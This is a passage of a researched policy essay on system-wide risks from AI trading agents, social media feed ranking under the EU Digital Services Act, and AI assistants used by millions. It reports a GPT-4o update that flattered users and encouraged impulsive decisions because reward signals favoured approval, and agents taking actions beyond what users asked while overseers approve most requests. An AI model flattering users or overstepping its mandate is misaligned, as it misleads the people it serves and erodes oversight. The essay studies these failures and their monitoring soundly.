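Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the price, recent trends and analysts' views. Some agreement is desirable, since all the models should buy a share that is clearly too cheap. The researchers therefore subtracted the part of each trade explained by the gap between the share's price and its true value, and compared what was left. The more capable two models were, the more alike these remaining choices tended to be. Whether both came from the same company made no significant difference.

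On average, the models shared about half of the variation in these choices. Under the effective-number formula, a correlation of about 0.48 means that any number of such models would count as at most about two independent traders. The result rests on 21 pairs from only seven models, so one unusual model would affect six of the pairs.

Similar behaviour did not always do harm. In a simulated market for one share, prices followed the true value more closely as AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then falsely told every AI trader, in the same commentary, that the displayed estimate of the share's value was 25 to 30% too high. With only AI traders, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this test, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time.

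The commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so the test partly measured whether the models followed instructions. Each simulated market used only one AI model, so the experiment does not show how a mixture would have behaved. However, the results show that the quality of the shared information can matter more than the quality of the trader.

Herding, in the narrow sense, means ignoring one's own information to copy others. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a US Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an experiment that other economists had run with 32 finance professionals. Participants trade an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each can see what earlier participants did and receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time.

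The four AI models followed their own signal in 61 to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46 to 51% for the professionals. They ignored their signal to trade with or against the crowd in 0 to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people. AI trading might therefore lead to fewer price bubbles.

Copying others is sometimes the better choice. Suppose the price stays at 50 and three earlier participants have bought, each on a good signal. A fourth participant with a bad signal should still buy, because three good signals and one bad one give odds of 49 to 9, or 84%, that the asset is worth 100. The models usually failed to copy in such cases. When Hansen and Lee told them when copying would be profitable, they copied in 47% of decisions in one version of the experiment, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency.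 A firm that wants its agents to make money therefore has a reason to teach them to herd.

The two studies are compatible. Ross and colleagues' models acted alike without seeing one another's trades, much as related hiring software can reject the same person at several employers, an effect known as algorithmic monoculture. Hansen and Lee's models were released in 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

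The type of AI also matters. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, simulates investors who must decide whether to withdraw money from a fund. Withdrawals hurt those who stay, so each investor's best choice depends on what the others do. Programs that learned by trial and error withdrew too often when there was a risk of default, even from sound funds, because a few bad losses weighed heavily on what they learned. Language models reasoned about the average outcome and did not make this mistake. But when the result depended entirely on what other investors did, copies of the same model formed different expectations, and the outcome became hard to predict. Giving each copy slightly different private information made their decisions more consistent.

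### Varying the rules instead of the models

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, reports that using more model suppliers did nothing to reduce market-wide selling in a simulation of AI agents that manage people's savings. More suppliers might be expected to help if similar models act alike. The result comes from one author's model, whose agents follow rules that imitate language models instead of using them.

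Kohli assumed that many of the agents also follow protective rules. One kind tells an agent to sell shares when prices become more volatile, and another tells it to halve a client's investments after a 15% loss. Each rule protects the client who has it, but when prices fall, the agents sell for many clients at once. Something similar happened in October 1987, when investors were using formulas that sold as prices fell to manage $60 billion to $90 billion of shares. The crash that month led to the first US circuit breakers.

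The simulation measured how far the agents pushed the whole market down in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The table shows how this changed when the agents managed 5% of the market.

| Change | Effect on the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI suppliers instead of one dominant one | No measurable effect |
| Spreading each sale over five days | 24% smaller |
| Giving clients' protective rules different settings | 52% smaller |
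| Limiting the agents' share of trading once it passes 20% of volume | 35% smaller |
| The last three together | 63% smaller |

Adding suppliers made no difference because the models' recommendations mostly moved money from one share to another, while the protective rules sold everything. Varying the rules and spreading out the sales serve much the same purpose as the random delay in British car chargers. The combined measures had no measurable cost for clients, and the reduction stayed between 59% and 70% when Kohli changed 14 of the study's modelling assumptions one at a time.

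Using several suppliers reduced the market's fall when one failed. An error at a supplier that served 80% of the agents pushed the market down by about 1%, compared with 0.2% for an error at one of ten equal suppliers.

The model leaves out investors who would deliberately buy when the agents sell too cheaply, whose buying could make the falls smaller. It also leaves out investors who would sell ahead of the agents, whose selling could make the falls larger. Because the model advances one trading day at a time, it cannot show whether the same measures would help in a crash that lasts minutes.

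Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, simulated faster events in which a false headline led AI traders to sell together. The US pause on trading in single shares did not start in any of these runs. Automatic halts and loss limits that operated outside the AI model prevented the crash. A limit that the model itself has to apply is less reliable, because the model that misreads the headline would also have to decide to stop.

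### What central banks and regulators propose

Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, set out the Bank's thinking in *Agents of change*, a conference speech in June. She said that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. If AI agents respond in similar ways to the same events, they could make prices swing more in a crisis. Regulators should therefore ask whether the financial system can observe and contain the agents' combined behaviour, as well as whether each firm uses its models well.

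Breeden said it was "unlikely to be realistic" for a person to approve every action an agent takes. The Bank is considering whether agents' goals could include public objectives such as stability. It is also asking whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch that would limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

A switch that stopped only AI agents would remove those that were buying along with those that were selling. Prices could then fall further, as they did in the 2010 Flash Crash when many firms' systems withdrew. A market-wide halt avoids this problem, as does a limit like Kohli's, which slows the agents down without shutting them out.

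The Financial Stability Board (2026), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, consulted in June on 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that adopt AI. The practices are not an international standard, and the Board cannot enforce them. In the draft, the Board suggested that firms require human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain size, according to TechCentral (2026). It also cited a survey in which 52% of financial firms were already using or testing AI agents.

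The final version of 15 October goes further by recommending that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The Board also dropped its earlier suggestion that firms might treat agents as "synthetic employees", and now warns that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. According to the report, as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), an agent's abilities can also change if it gains new tools or instructions. A firm's approval of an agent may therefore become out of date.

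Approval triggers can stop one agent from making a disastrous trade, but they apply to each firm's decisions separately. Suppose every firm requires approval for sales above $1 million. If 5,000 agents at different firms each sell $900,000 of shares after the same headline, their sales total $4.5 billion, more than the order that preceded the Flash Crash, and none of them requires approval.

Central banks do not yet know how likely that is. *Project Logos* (2026), which the Bank for International Settlements launched in June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, is meant to help them find out. It will place language models in a simulated market as portfolio managers, compare them with managers that follow fixed rules, and look for the conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. The partners have not published any results.

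### What people can do when losses build up in seconds

The EU requires trading firms' monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. If a problem had begun 15 seconds before the E-mini stopped falling, an alert five seconds later would have left someone ten seconds to understand it and act. Knight's staff made things worse even though they had 45 minutes. People therefore have to set the limits beforehand, as with the sudden swings in data centres' power use.

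Before the Flash Crash, a person decided to sell $4.1 billion of futures with no limit on price. That decision deserved a review, and a colleague could have questioned it in a few minutes before the first sale. People can review the instructions that govern thousands of trades even when they cannot review each trade. This is harder with AI agents because a firm gives them a goal instead of a formula, so a reviewer cannot tell from the instructions what they will do. Limits on price, speed and losses that are enforced outside the model are easier to check.

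A 15-minute halt also gives people time to act during a crash. They can check whether a headline is false, correct faulty data, switch off a broken program and decide whether to offer to buy. To do this they need information about the whole market, which nobody could get quickly in 2010. In 2012 the SEC ordered a combined record of orders across US exchanges, but designed it to receive firms' reports by the following morning. The record helps investigators, while exchanges still have to rely on prices to decide when to halt trading.

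After the crash, people decided which trades would stand. On the evening of 6 May 2010, the exchanges and the brokers' regulator agreed to cancel trades made at least 60% away from the 2.40 p.m. price. An investor who had sold at 59% below that price had to accept the loss.

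## Social media feeds and the EU's duty to assess overall risks

Since 2023, EU law has required the largest platforms to assess how social media feeds, the streams of posts that software selects for each user, affect a population's mood or politics. Researchers have estimated these effects in experiments, but nobody has a measure of them comparable to a stock index. An exchange can halt trading after a 7% fall because it measures the index continuously.

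### How a feed chooses the next post

When someone opens a feed, the software collects candidate posts, and a model predicts how likely this person is to like each one, reply to it, share it or react in some other way. The software multiplies each probability p by a weight w that the company has chosen, and shows the posts with the highest totals first:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_k p_k

Twitter, now X, published its weights in 2023, though they have probably changed since. The table applies some of them to two posts with invented probabilities.

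| Reaction | Weight | Friend's holiday photo | Insult to a political party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 4% |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.5% | 3% |
| Share | 1 | 0.5% | 1% |
| Mute, block or ask to see less | −74 | 0% | 0.1% |
| Score | | 0.12 | 0.36 |

This user is more likely to like the photo, but the insult scores three times as high because people reply to it.

A reviewer who looked at this ranking would find little to correct, because both posts are lawful, the predictions may be accurate, and one insult does hardly any harm. There are also too many rankings to check. If 45 million people each saw 158 posts a day, the average in an experiment on X, the software would choose about seven billion posts daily. At 1.2 seconds each, the pace of Cigna's doctors, checking them would take about 300,000 people working eight hours a day.

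Even those reviewers could miss a harm that comes from repetition. TikTok's feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (2026). A teenager who watches one video about sadness to the end may get another, and then dozens, each of which would be harmless by itself.

### Experiments that changed the feed

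Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested whether the ranking of social media feeds changes how Americans feel about their political opponents (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). Participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their X feeds, so the researchers did not need the company's cooperation.

A language model checked every political post for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four signs made up about 11% of the feed. Participants saw their normal feeds for three days. For the next seven days, the extension moved these posts far down some participants' feeds and added more of them to other participants' feeds. Two control groups kept their normal feeds.

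The 1,256 people who finished the study rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers compare each difference to about three years of rising hostility in the United States. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals that run from almost zero to more than four degrees. The effects were also similar in size although exposure fell by 91% in one group and rose by only 23% in the other, which is hard to explain if each hostile post has the same effect.

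About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, said concerns about censorship kept the team from removing anything from the feeds, according to Northeastern University.

Larger experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election found little effect. Academics designed them with Meta, which owns both platforms and changed the feeds of users who had agreed to take part. Andrew Guess, Brendan Nyhan and their co-authors published the results in 2023.

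| Platform and year | Change to the feed | People | Length | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, 2024 | Hostile posts moved down or added | 1,256 | 7 days | About 2 degrees either way |
| Facebook, 2020 | Newest posts first | 23,391 | 3 months | None detected |
| Instagram, 2020 | Newest posts first | 21,373 | 3 months | None detected |
| Facebook, 2020 | No reshared posts | 23,402 | 3 months | None detected |
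| Facebook, 2020 | A third fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 | 3 months | None detected |

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Nyhan's team could rule out effects of about 0.12 standard deviations or more. If ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of around 20 degrees, the effect on X was about 0.1 standard deviations, which the Facebook experiment could have missed. The experiments also changed feeds in different ways. Showing the newest posts first on Facebook reduced uncivil posts but increased political posts and posts from untrustworthy sources, and these effects may have offset one another.

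The Facebook comparison had another weakness, which Chhandak Bagchi and co-authors pointed out in 2024. Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the control group saw less misinformation than usual for part of the experiment.

### Why a short trial can miss the effect on a society

An experiment compares people whose feeds have changed with people whose feeds have not, but both groups live in the same society. If politicians and newspapers learn that insults get replies and so write more insults, both groups will read them, and the comparison cannot detect the change.

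Effects can also spread between people. Suppose that a new ranking raises a user's hostility by a degrees, and that each extra degree of average hostility in society raises everyone's by s degrees. A trial with a few thousand people hardly changes the average, so it measures a. If everyone gets the new ranking, the average rises by an amount H that includes its own influence:

H = a + sH, and therefore H = a / (1 − s)

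With a = 2 and s = 0.5, the total effect H is 4 degrees, twice what the trial measured. With s = 0.8, it is 10 degrees. Nobody has measured s for social media. If the true value of a is zero, H is also zero, because the formula only enlarges an existing effect.

The short length of the experiments is another problem. Most Facebook users in 2020 had spent years with the old ranking, and three months may have been too short to undo its influence. Short trials may also overstate effects that later fade. On X, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but the difference was no longer significant in the survey after the experiment.

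### The rights of individual users

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) provides for both review of individual decisions and oversight of their cumulative effects. The table lists its main duties, with article numbers.

| Article | Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Give users reasons for removing or demoting a post that is illegal or breaks the rules | All hosting services |
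| 20 | Handle complaints free of charge, with staff supervising the decisions | Platforms, except small ones |
| 21 | Cooperate with certified outside bodies that settle disputes | Platforms, except small ones |
| 34 | Assess systemic risks every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on them | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
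| 35 | Reduce these risks | The same |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year | The same |
| 40 | Give regulators and researchers access to data | The same |
| 42 | Publish the assessments and audits | The same |

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a platform to explain itself if it demotes a post for breaking the rules, but not if the post ranks low because it is predicted to get few replies. Article 27 requires platforms to describe the main criteria behind their recommendations, and Article 38 requires the largest ones to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. These articles let a user leave the personalised feed, but one user's choice has only a tiny effect on everyone else.

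The outside bodies cannot impose a binding settlement, and some platforms' own complaint systems have also been poor. TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* describes commitments Meta made in November 2026 after the Commission threatened a fine. Users will need two clicks to report illegal content instead of 11 to 20, and people who appeal against a removal will be able to say why they disagree.

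### Douek's argument for judging the system

In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues that rights of this kind produce "accountability theatre". She thinks lawmakers wrongly picture moderation as a court that hears one post at a time, where more appeals make the platform fairer. But platforms handle so many posts, so quickly, that the important decisions come before any individual case.

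Suppose software checks a billion posts a day. If it wrongly removes 0.2% of them instead of 0.1%, users lose another million posts daily. The company determines this error rate when it sets the software's threshold, and it may accept more mistakes to catch more threats. An appeal can restore a post but doesn't change the threshold. Douek therefore wants regulation to focus on earlier decisions, such as setting the threshold. One of Douek's proposals is to separate the staff who enforce the rules from those responsible for growth and lobbying.

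In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, the legal scholar Kate Klonick replied to Douek that researchers had already described moderation as a system, so Douek was attacking a view that few of them held. Ari Waldman praised Douek's article in a review on Jotwell but warned that companies could satisfy such rules with paperwork. Appeals also produce information about the system, as Carney's ruling on a single Robodebt case did.

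### What counts as a systemic risk

The DSA adopts much of Douek's approach in Article 34, which covers risks from the design, functioning or use of a service, including its algorithms. They fall into four groups:

1. The spread of illegal content.
2. Negative effects on fundamental rights, including freedom of expression.
3. Negative effects on civic discourse, elections or public security.
4. Negative effects on public health, children, gender-based violence, and people's physical and mental wellbeing.

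Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining systemic risk* that the articles shift scrutiny from content to the systems that distribute it. The duty resembles cumulative impact assessment in environmental law and requires platforms to act on the results. Measures under Article 35 must be reasonable, proportionate and effective, and may include changes to the recommendation algorithm. The Commission can fine a platform that breaks these rules up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

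### The quality of the published assessments

Platforms have published three rounds of risk reports since late 2024. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) points out that the reports do not show whether the companies keep users safe. They have also become harder to compare. Meta merged the reports for Facebook and Instagram, cut their length by 45% and changed how it ranks risks. TikTok, Bing and others also changed their methods.

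The audits leave gaps where an independent opinion would be most useful. Many auditors declined to judge areas that regulators were investigating because they said the regulators had better information. KPMG, which audits TikTok, left out several subjects, including the protection of minors. Deloitte excluded seven risks at the online marketplace Shein, some of them related to how Shein explains its recommendations and lets users change them. This caution is understandable, but regulators investigate because they suspect a problem, and the Commission keeps most of its evidence confidential. The public may therefore learn least about the most serious risks until a case ends.

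Some auditors did contradict their clients. The marketplace AliExpress rated its risk of fraud as "very low", but its auditor, FTI Consulting, found that the company had not shown that its measures against illegal products were effective enough. FTI also rated the pornography site Pornhub as non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

Meta's 2026 report includes an example from Maldita, a Spanish fact-checking organisation, in which almost 60 fraudulent pages bought more than 570 advertisements that received nearly a million views. Almost half of the advertisements ran for four hours or less to avoid detection, so a review prompted by a user's complaint would often have come too late.

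### Commission findings and fines

The Commission had issued three fines under the DSA by July 2026, according to *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026).

| Company | Date | Fine | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2025 | €120 million | Misleading verification badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements and limits on researchers' access to data |
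| Temu | May 2026 | €200 million | Poor assessment of the risk from illegal products |
| AliExpress | July 2026 | €550 million | Poor assessment and reduction of the same risk |

The X case concerned transparency and deceptive design, and the other two concerned shopping sites. None of the three fines was for the cumulative effect of a social media feed.

Illegal products are easier to measure than political hostility. Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence from its own platform, according to The Paypers' *The European Commission fines Temu EUR 200 mln for DSA violations*. An independent organisation bought products for the Commission and found that a high proportion of the chargers failed basic safety tests. Such test purchases serve a similar purpose to a random-sample audit of insurance denials, though a high failure rate among chargers is weak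 evidence about other products. AliExpress had its own figure, but according to The Brussels Times' *EU fines AliExpress €550m as moderation failures leave users at risk*, this single indicator did not properly measure how well the company kept illegal products off the site. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate.

The Commission's findings on feeds are still preliminary, so the companies can contest them before any final decision. In February 2026 the Commission objected to addictive features of TikTok such as infinite scroll, and on 6 November it addressed "rabbit holes" of similar videos. According to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful 'rabbit hole' recommendations*, the Commission found that the algorithm gives viewing time priority over a user's request to see less of something. It suggested that TikTok give more weight to such requests and stop using viewing time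 to choose videos. This would mean raising one weight in the scoring formula and setting another to zero, which would change every later ranking without anyone reviewing the rankings individually.

On 3 December the Commission issued a preliminary finding against Meta over scam advertisements. Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that millions of these advertisements had appeared billions of times in the EU. Meta had identified the risk, but the risk remained largely unchanged across the company's first four annual assessments. These required assessments gave the Commission a record it could use as evidence, but they did not solve the problem.

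Enforcement is also slow. The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024 and took 33 months to reach a preliminary view on rabbit holes, while the feed kept running.

### Researchers' access to data

Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data from the platforms. Paragraph 12 covers publicly visible data, such as posts anyone can see. Under paragraph 4, researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks. This procedure opened in October 2025.

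Platforms have resisted giving even access to public data, the easier kind. The Commission fined X partly for limiting that access (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*), and in October 2025 it issued preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta over public data.

*How Has the DSA Performed in Protecting Election Integrity?* (Quaritsch, 2026) examines recent elections in Romania, Germany and Poland and finds that outsiders still know too little to judge whether the platforms' measures are sufficient. In Romania, the intelligence services, not researchers, uncovered a coordinated campaign of more than 25,000 TikTok accounts.

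Researchers would also need more than data to repeat the experiments described above, because they would have to change what users see. Michael Wagner, the independent observer of the 2020 studies, described the academics' position as "independence by permission", since Meta decided which experiments were possible. Piccardi and colleagues avoided this dependence on the platform by using their extension, but they could not access all of X's posts, so they had to take the hostile posts they added from other participants' feeds. Their method also worked only in a desktop browser.

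### Vague risks, self-assessment and free speech

Griffin (2025) argues in *Governing platforms through corporate risk management* that the DSA's list of risks is so broad that almost any complaint about a platform fits it. The law does not define "civic discourse", and people disagree about what good discourse is. A company that reports a "low" risk to civic discourse is therefore partly expressing an opinion, whereas everyone can check the number for a transformer's limit or a fall in share prices.

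Vagueness matters more because companies assess themselves. They choose the indicators, hold most of the data and pay the auditors, so Griffin expects the system to favour their interests. The cases against Temu and AliExpress show that the Commission can reject a poor assessment if it collects its own evidence. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a blog post for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, sees the same approach in the Commission's preliminary finding on children under 13, where it called Meta's assessment "incomplete and arbitrary" for not adequately considering outside evidence.

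More precise rules would reduce the companies' discretion but give governments more influence over what people read. Griffin acknowledges that governments could abuse such rules for political ends. The dispute is already political in the United States, where the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee published the Commission's confidential decision on X in January 2026. In *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*, Alaphilippe (2026) argues that the Commission should have published it first, because the text would have helped refute claims that the EU was censoring speech.

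The danger to speech depends on what a regulator asks a platform to change. The Commission suggested that TikTok ignore viewing time, a change that would apply to every video regardless of the opinion it expresses. Moving hostile posts down the feed requires a person or a language model to decide which political posts are hostile. It would be far more intrusive for a government to order this, but it measurably improved feelings between the parties on X. Showing the newest posts first, regardless of content, had no detectable effect on attitudes in 2020.

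## AI assistants and agents used by millions of people

Outside researchers can read public posts on social media, but conversations with an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude are private, so usually only the company that runs the assistant can count what happens in them. These counts matter because even rare harms add up across so many conversations. If an assistant holds 100 million conversations a day and does harm in one out of every 10,000, it does harm 10,000 times a day.

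A harm that occurs in one in 10,000 conversations is easy to miss before release. Someone who reads 1,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of finding a single case. If an update doubled the rate to two in 10,000, a company comparing users with and without the update would need about 235,000 conversations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. It would also need a reliable way to recognise the harm. In April 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lacked one even for a common fault.

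### The update that made ChatGPT flatter people

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The new version praised users excessively, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions, a tendency AI researchers call sycophancy. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

During training, several reward signals score a model's answers, and high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a model update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes had each looked beneficial individually, but together they weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

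Training can come to favour flattery over honesty if user ratings are given too much weight. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.77 to 0.63. If they make up half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65. The order changes once the ratings' weight passes one third.

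The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that these users were also more likely to come back every day. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to praise the user. OpenAI did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before release, and it followed the test and trial results over the team's judgment.

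Users complained immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began returning everyone to an earlier version, which took about a day. The earlier version, from late March, was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, but OpenAI did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Public complaints exposed a sudden and ridiculous change but were much less effective against milder sycophancy.

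The ratings and return visits accurately measured how people reacted to the answers, but not whether the answers were honest or good for them. A larger trial would only have measured those reactions more precisely. One way to test for sycophancy is to ask a model the same question twice, with the user stating opposite opinions, and count how often the answer changes to match. Anthropic, the OpenAI competitor that makes Claude, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

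OpenAI promised to add such tests to its release process, let volunteers try some models early and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would block a release over behaviour problems even when the user trial looked good. This lets a few experienced testers overrule the results of a trial with many users. They can notice a change in tone, which appears in most conversations, but would probably never see a harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations.

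OpenAI began to look for rarer problems later that year. Its investigators had previously searched for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress. After releasing a less flattering model, GPT-5, in August 2025, the company analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms, since any group of 800 million people includes many with these conditions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died.

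### Studying conversations without reading them

Searching for distress means analysing private conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic does this without having staff read them. The Clio system works in four steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation, for example by stating its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group.
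3. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.

Analysts see only the remaining groups, arranged from broad themes to narrow ones. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio reconstructed the known topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups, although *CLIOPATRA* (2026) shows that such information can leak from summaries of this kind. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so analysing a day's 100 million conversations would cost roughly $49,000 at the same rate.

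Clio can find abuse that reviewing decisions one at a time would miss. It once revealed a large group of conversations, spread over many accounts, in which users all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were coordinated and removed them. Anthropic does not ban accounts automatically for appearing in a group, because the group may include innocent users.

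Clio's minimum group size protects privacy but also hides rare harms. If the minimum is 50 conversations, a harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would produce about ten cases in a sample of 100,000, and Clio would discard them. The sample would need more than 500,000 conversations for the group to usually meet the minimum, and the software would still have to recognise the cases as similar. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore switches off the size limit and the final privacy check. A small number of authorised staff can then trace the results to individual accounts.

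Clio also can't show what people do after a conversation ends. The models that summarise and sort the conversations make mistakes, so there may be a problem even when no worrying group appears.

### How often users hand over their judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to estimate how often an assistant could weaken a person's independent judgement. They analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first filtered out conversations where this was hardly a concern, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model then rated the rest on three risks, each as none, mild, moderate or severe. The table applies Anthropic's published rates for severe cases to 100 million conversations a day.

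| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Rate | Cases per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 | about 76,000 |
| Value judgements | The user relies on the assistant for moral judgements in general | 1 in 2,100 | about 48,000 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | about 17,000 |

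These conversations could do harm, but most contain no evidence that they did. The researchers found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it. The true numbers are probably higher, because people who regret something later seldom return to the conversation to say so.

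The rates are rough, and the researchers caution against treating the results as precise. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe ones. Estimates of rare outcomes are also sensitive to small errors. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that would account for about 50,000 of the 76,000 daily cases in the first row.

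About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe rating on at least one of the three risks, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Someone who asks every evening whether their partner is manipulating them therefore faces a much higher risk than the average across all conversations. The study examined each conversation separately, so it could not follow such a person over time.

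User ratings would have been as misleading here as they were at OpenAI. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave above-average ratings to those with moderate or severe potential for harm. Ratings were below average when users had visibly acted against their own values, but users who had adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations favourably. Moderate and severe cases also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, but one possible reason is that different people were giving ratings.

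They also examined a preference model, which predicts the answers people will prefer and helps to train the assistant. For each of 360 prompts written to tempt an assistant into taking over a decision, they generated up to 32 answers and picked the one the model scored highest. This neither reduced nor substantially increased the share of answers in which the assistant took over. Training on such scores may therefore leave the problem largely unchanged.

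How much of this a company should prevent is debatable. Users mostly asked for the verdicts and scripts they received, and many people sensibly defer to a doctor or a friend. Sharma and colleagues accept this and count deference as harmful only when it leads to false beliefs or to choices that conflict with the person's values. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and can miss patterns that develop over time. Detecting those patterns would require linking one person's conversations, which would weaken the privacy that Clio is meant to protect.

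### How often people approve what agents ask

A person can ignore an assistant's advice, but AI agents can buy things, book trips, send messages and delete files themselves. Companies therefore commonly make agents ask a person for permission before each action.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The high approval rate could be reasonable, since most commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, perhaps because a plan shows them the whole task.

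Anthropic tested how well people review an AI coding agent's requests for approval. The 1,053 paid testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through a coding session, one request was for a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked the same command in 937 cases (89%). The testers refused only six commands that the check missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

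The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that interrupt people less. Even so, the gap is very large. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for most individual and team users, but it recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

As users gain experience, they also give agents more freedom. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that new Claude Code users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. The increase may reflect justified trust, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep working. If a system uses past approvals to decide what to allow next, it could turn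 an inattentive habit into a standing permission.

People without a software background face a harder task, because they have to judge actions by their consequences. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 such people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, a second had a model review them, and a third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

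People who approved each action let 40% of the excessive ones through, the model let through about 46%, and people who set rules in advance let through 60%. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. The rules reduced approval requests from 18 to about 11 per person but did not reliably save time. Some of these approvals may have been deliberate, since people may welcome an action outside their original request.

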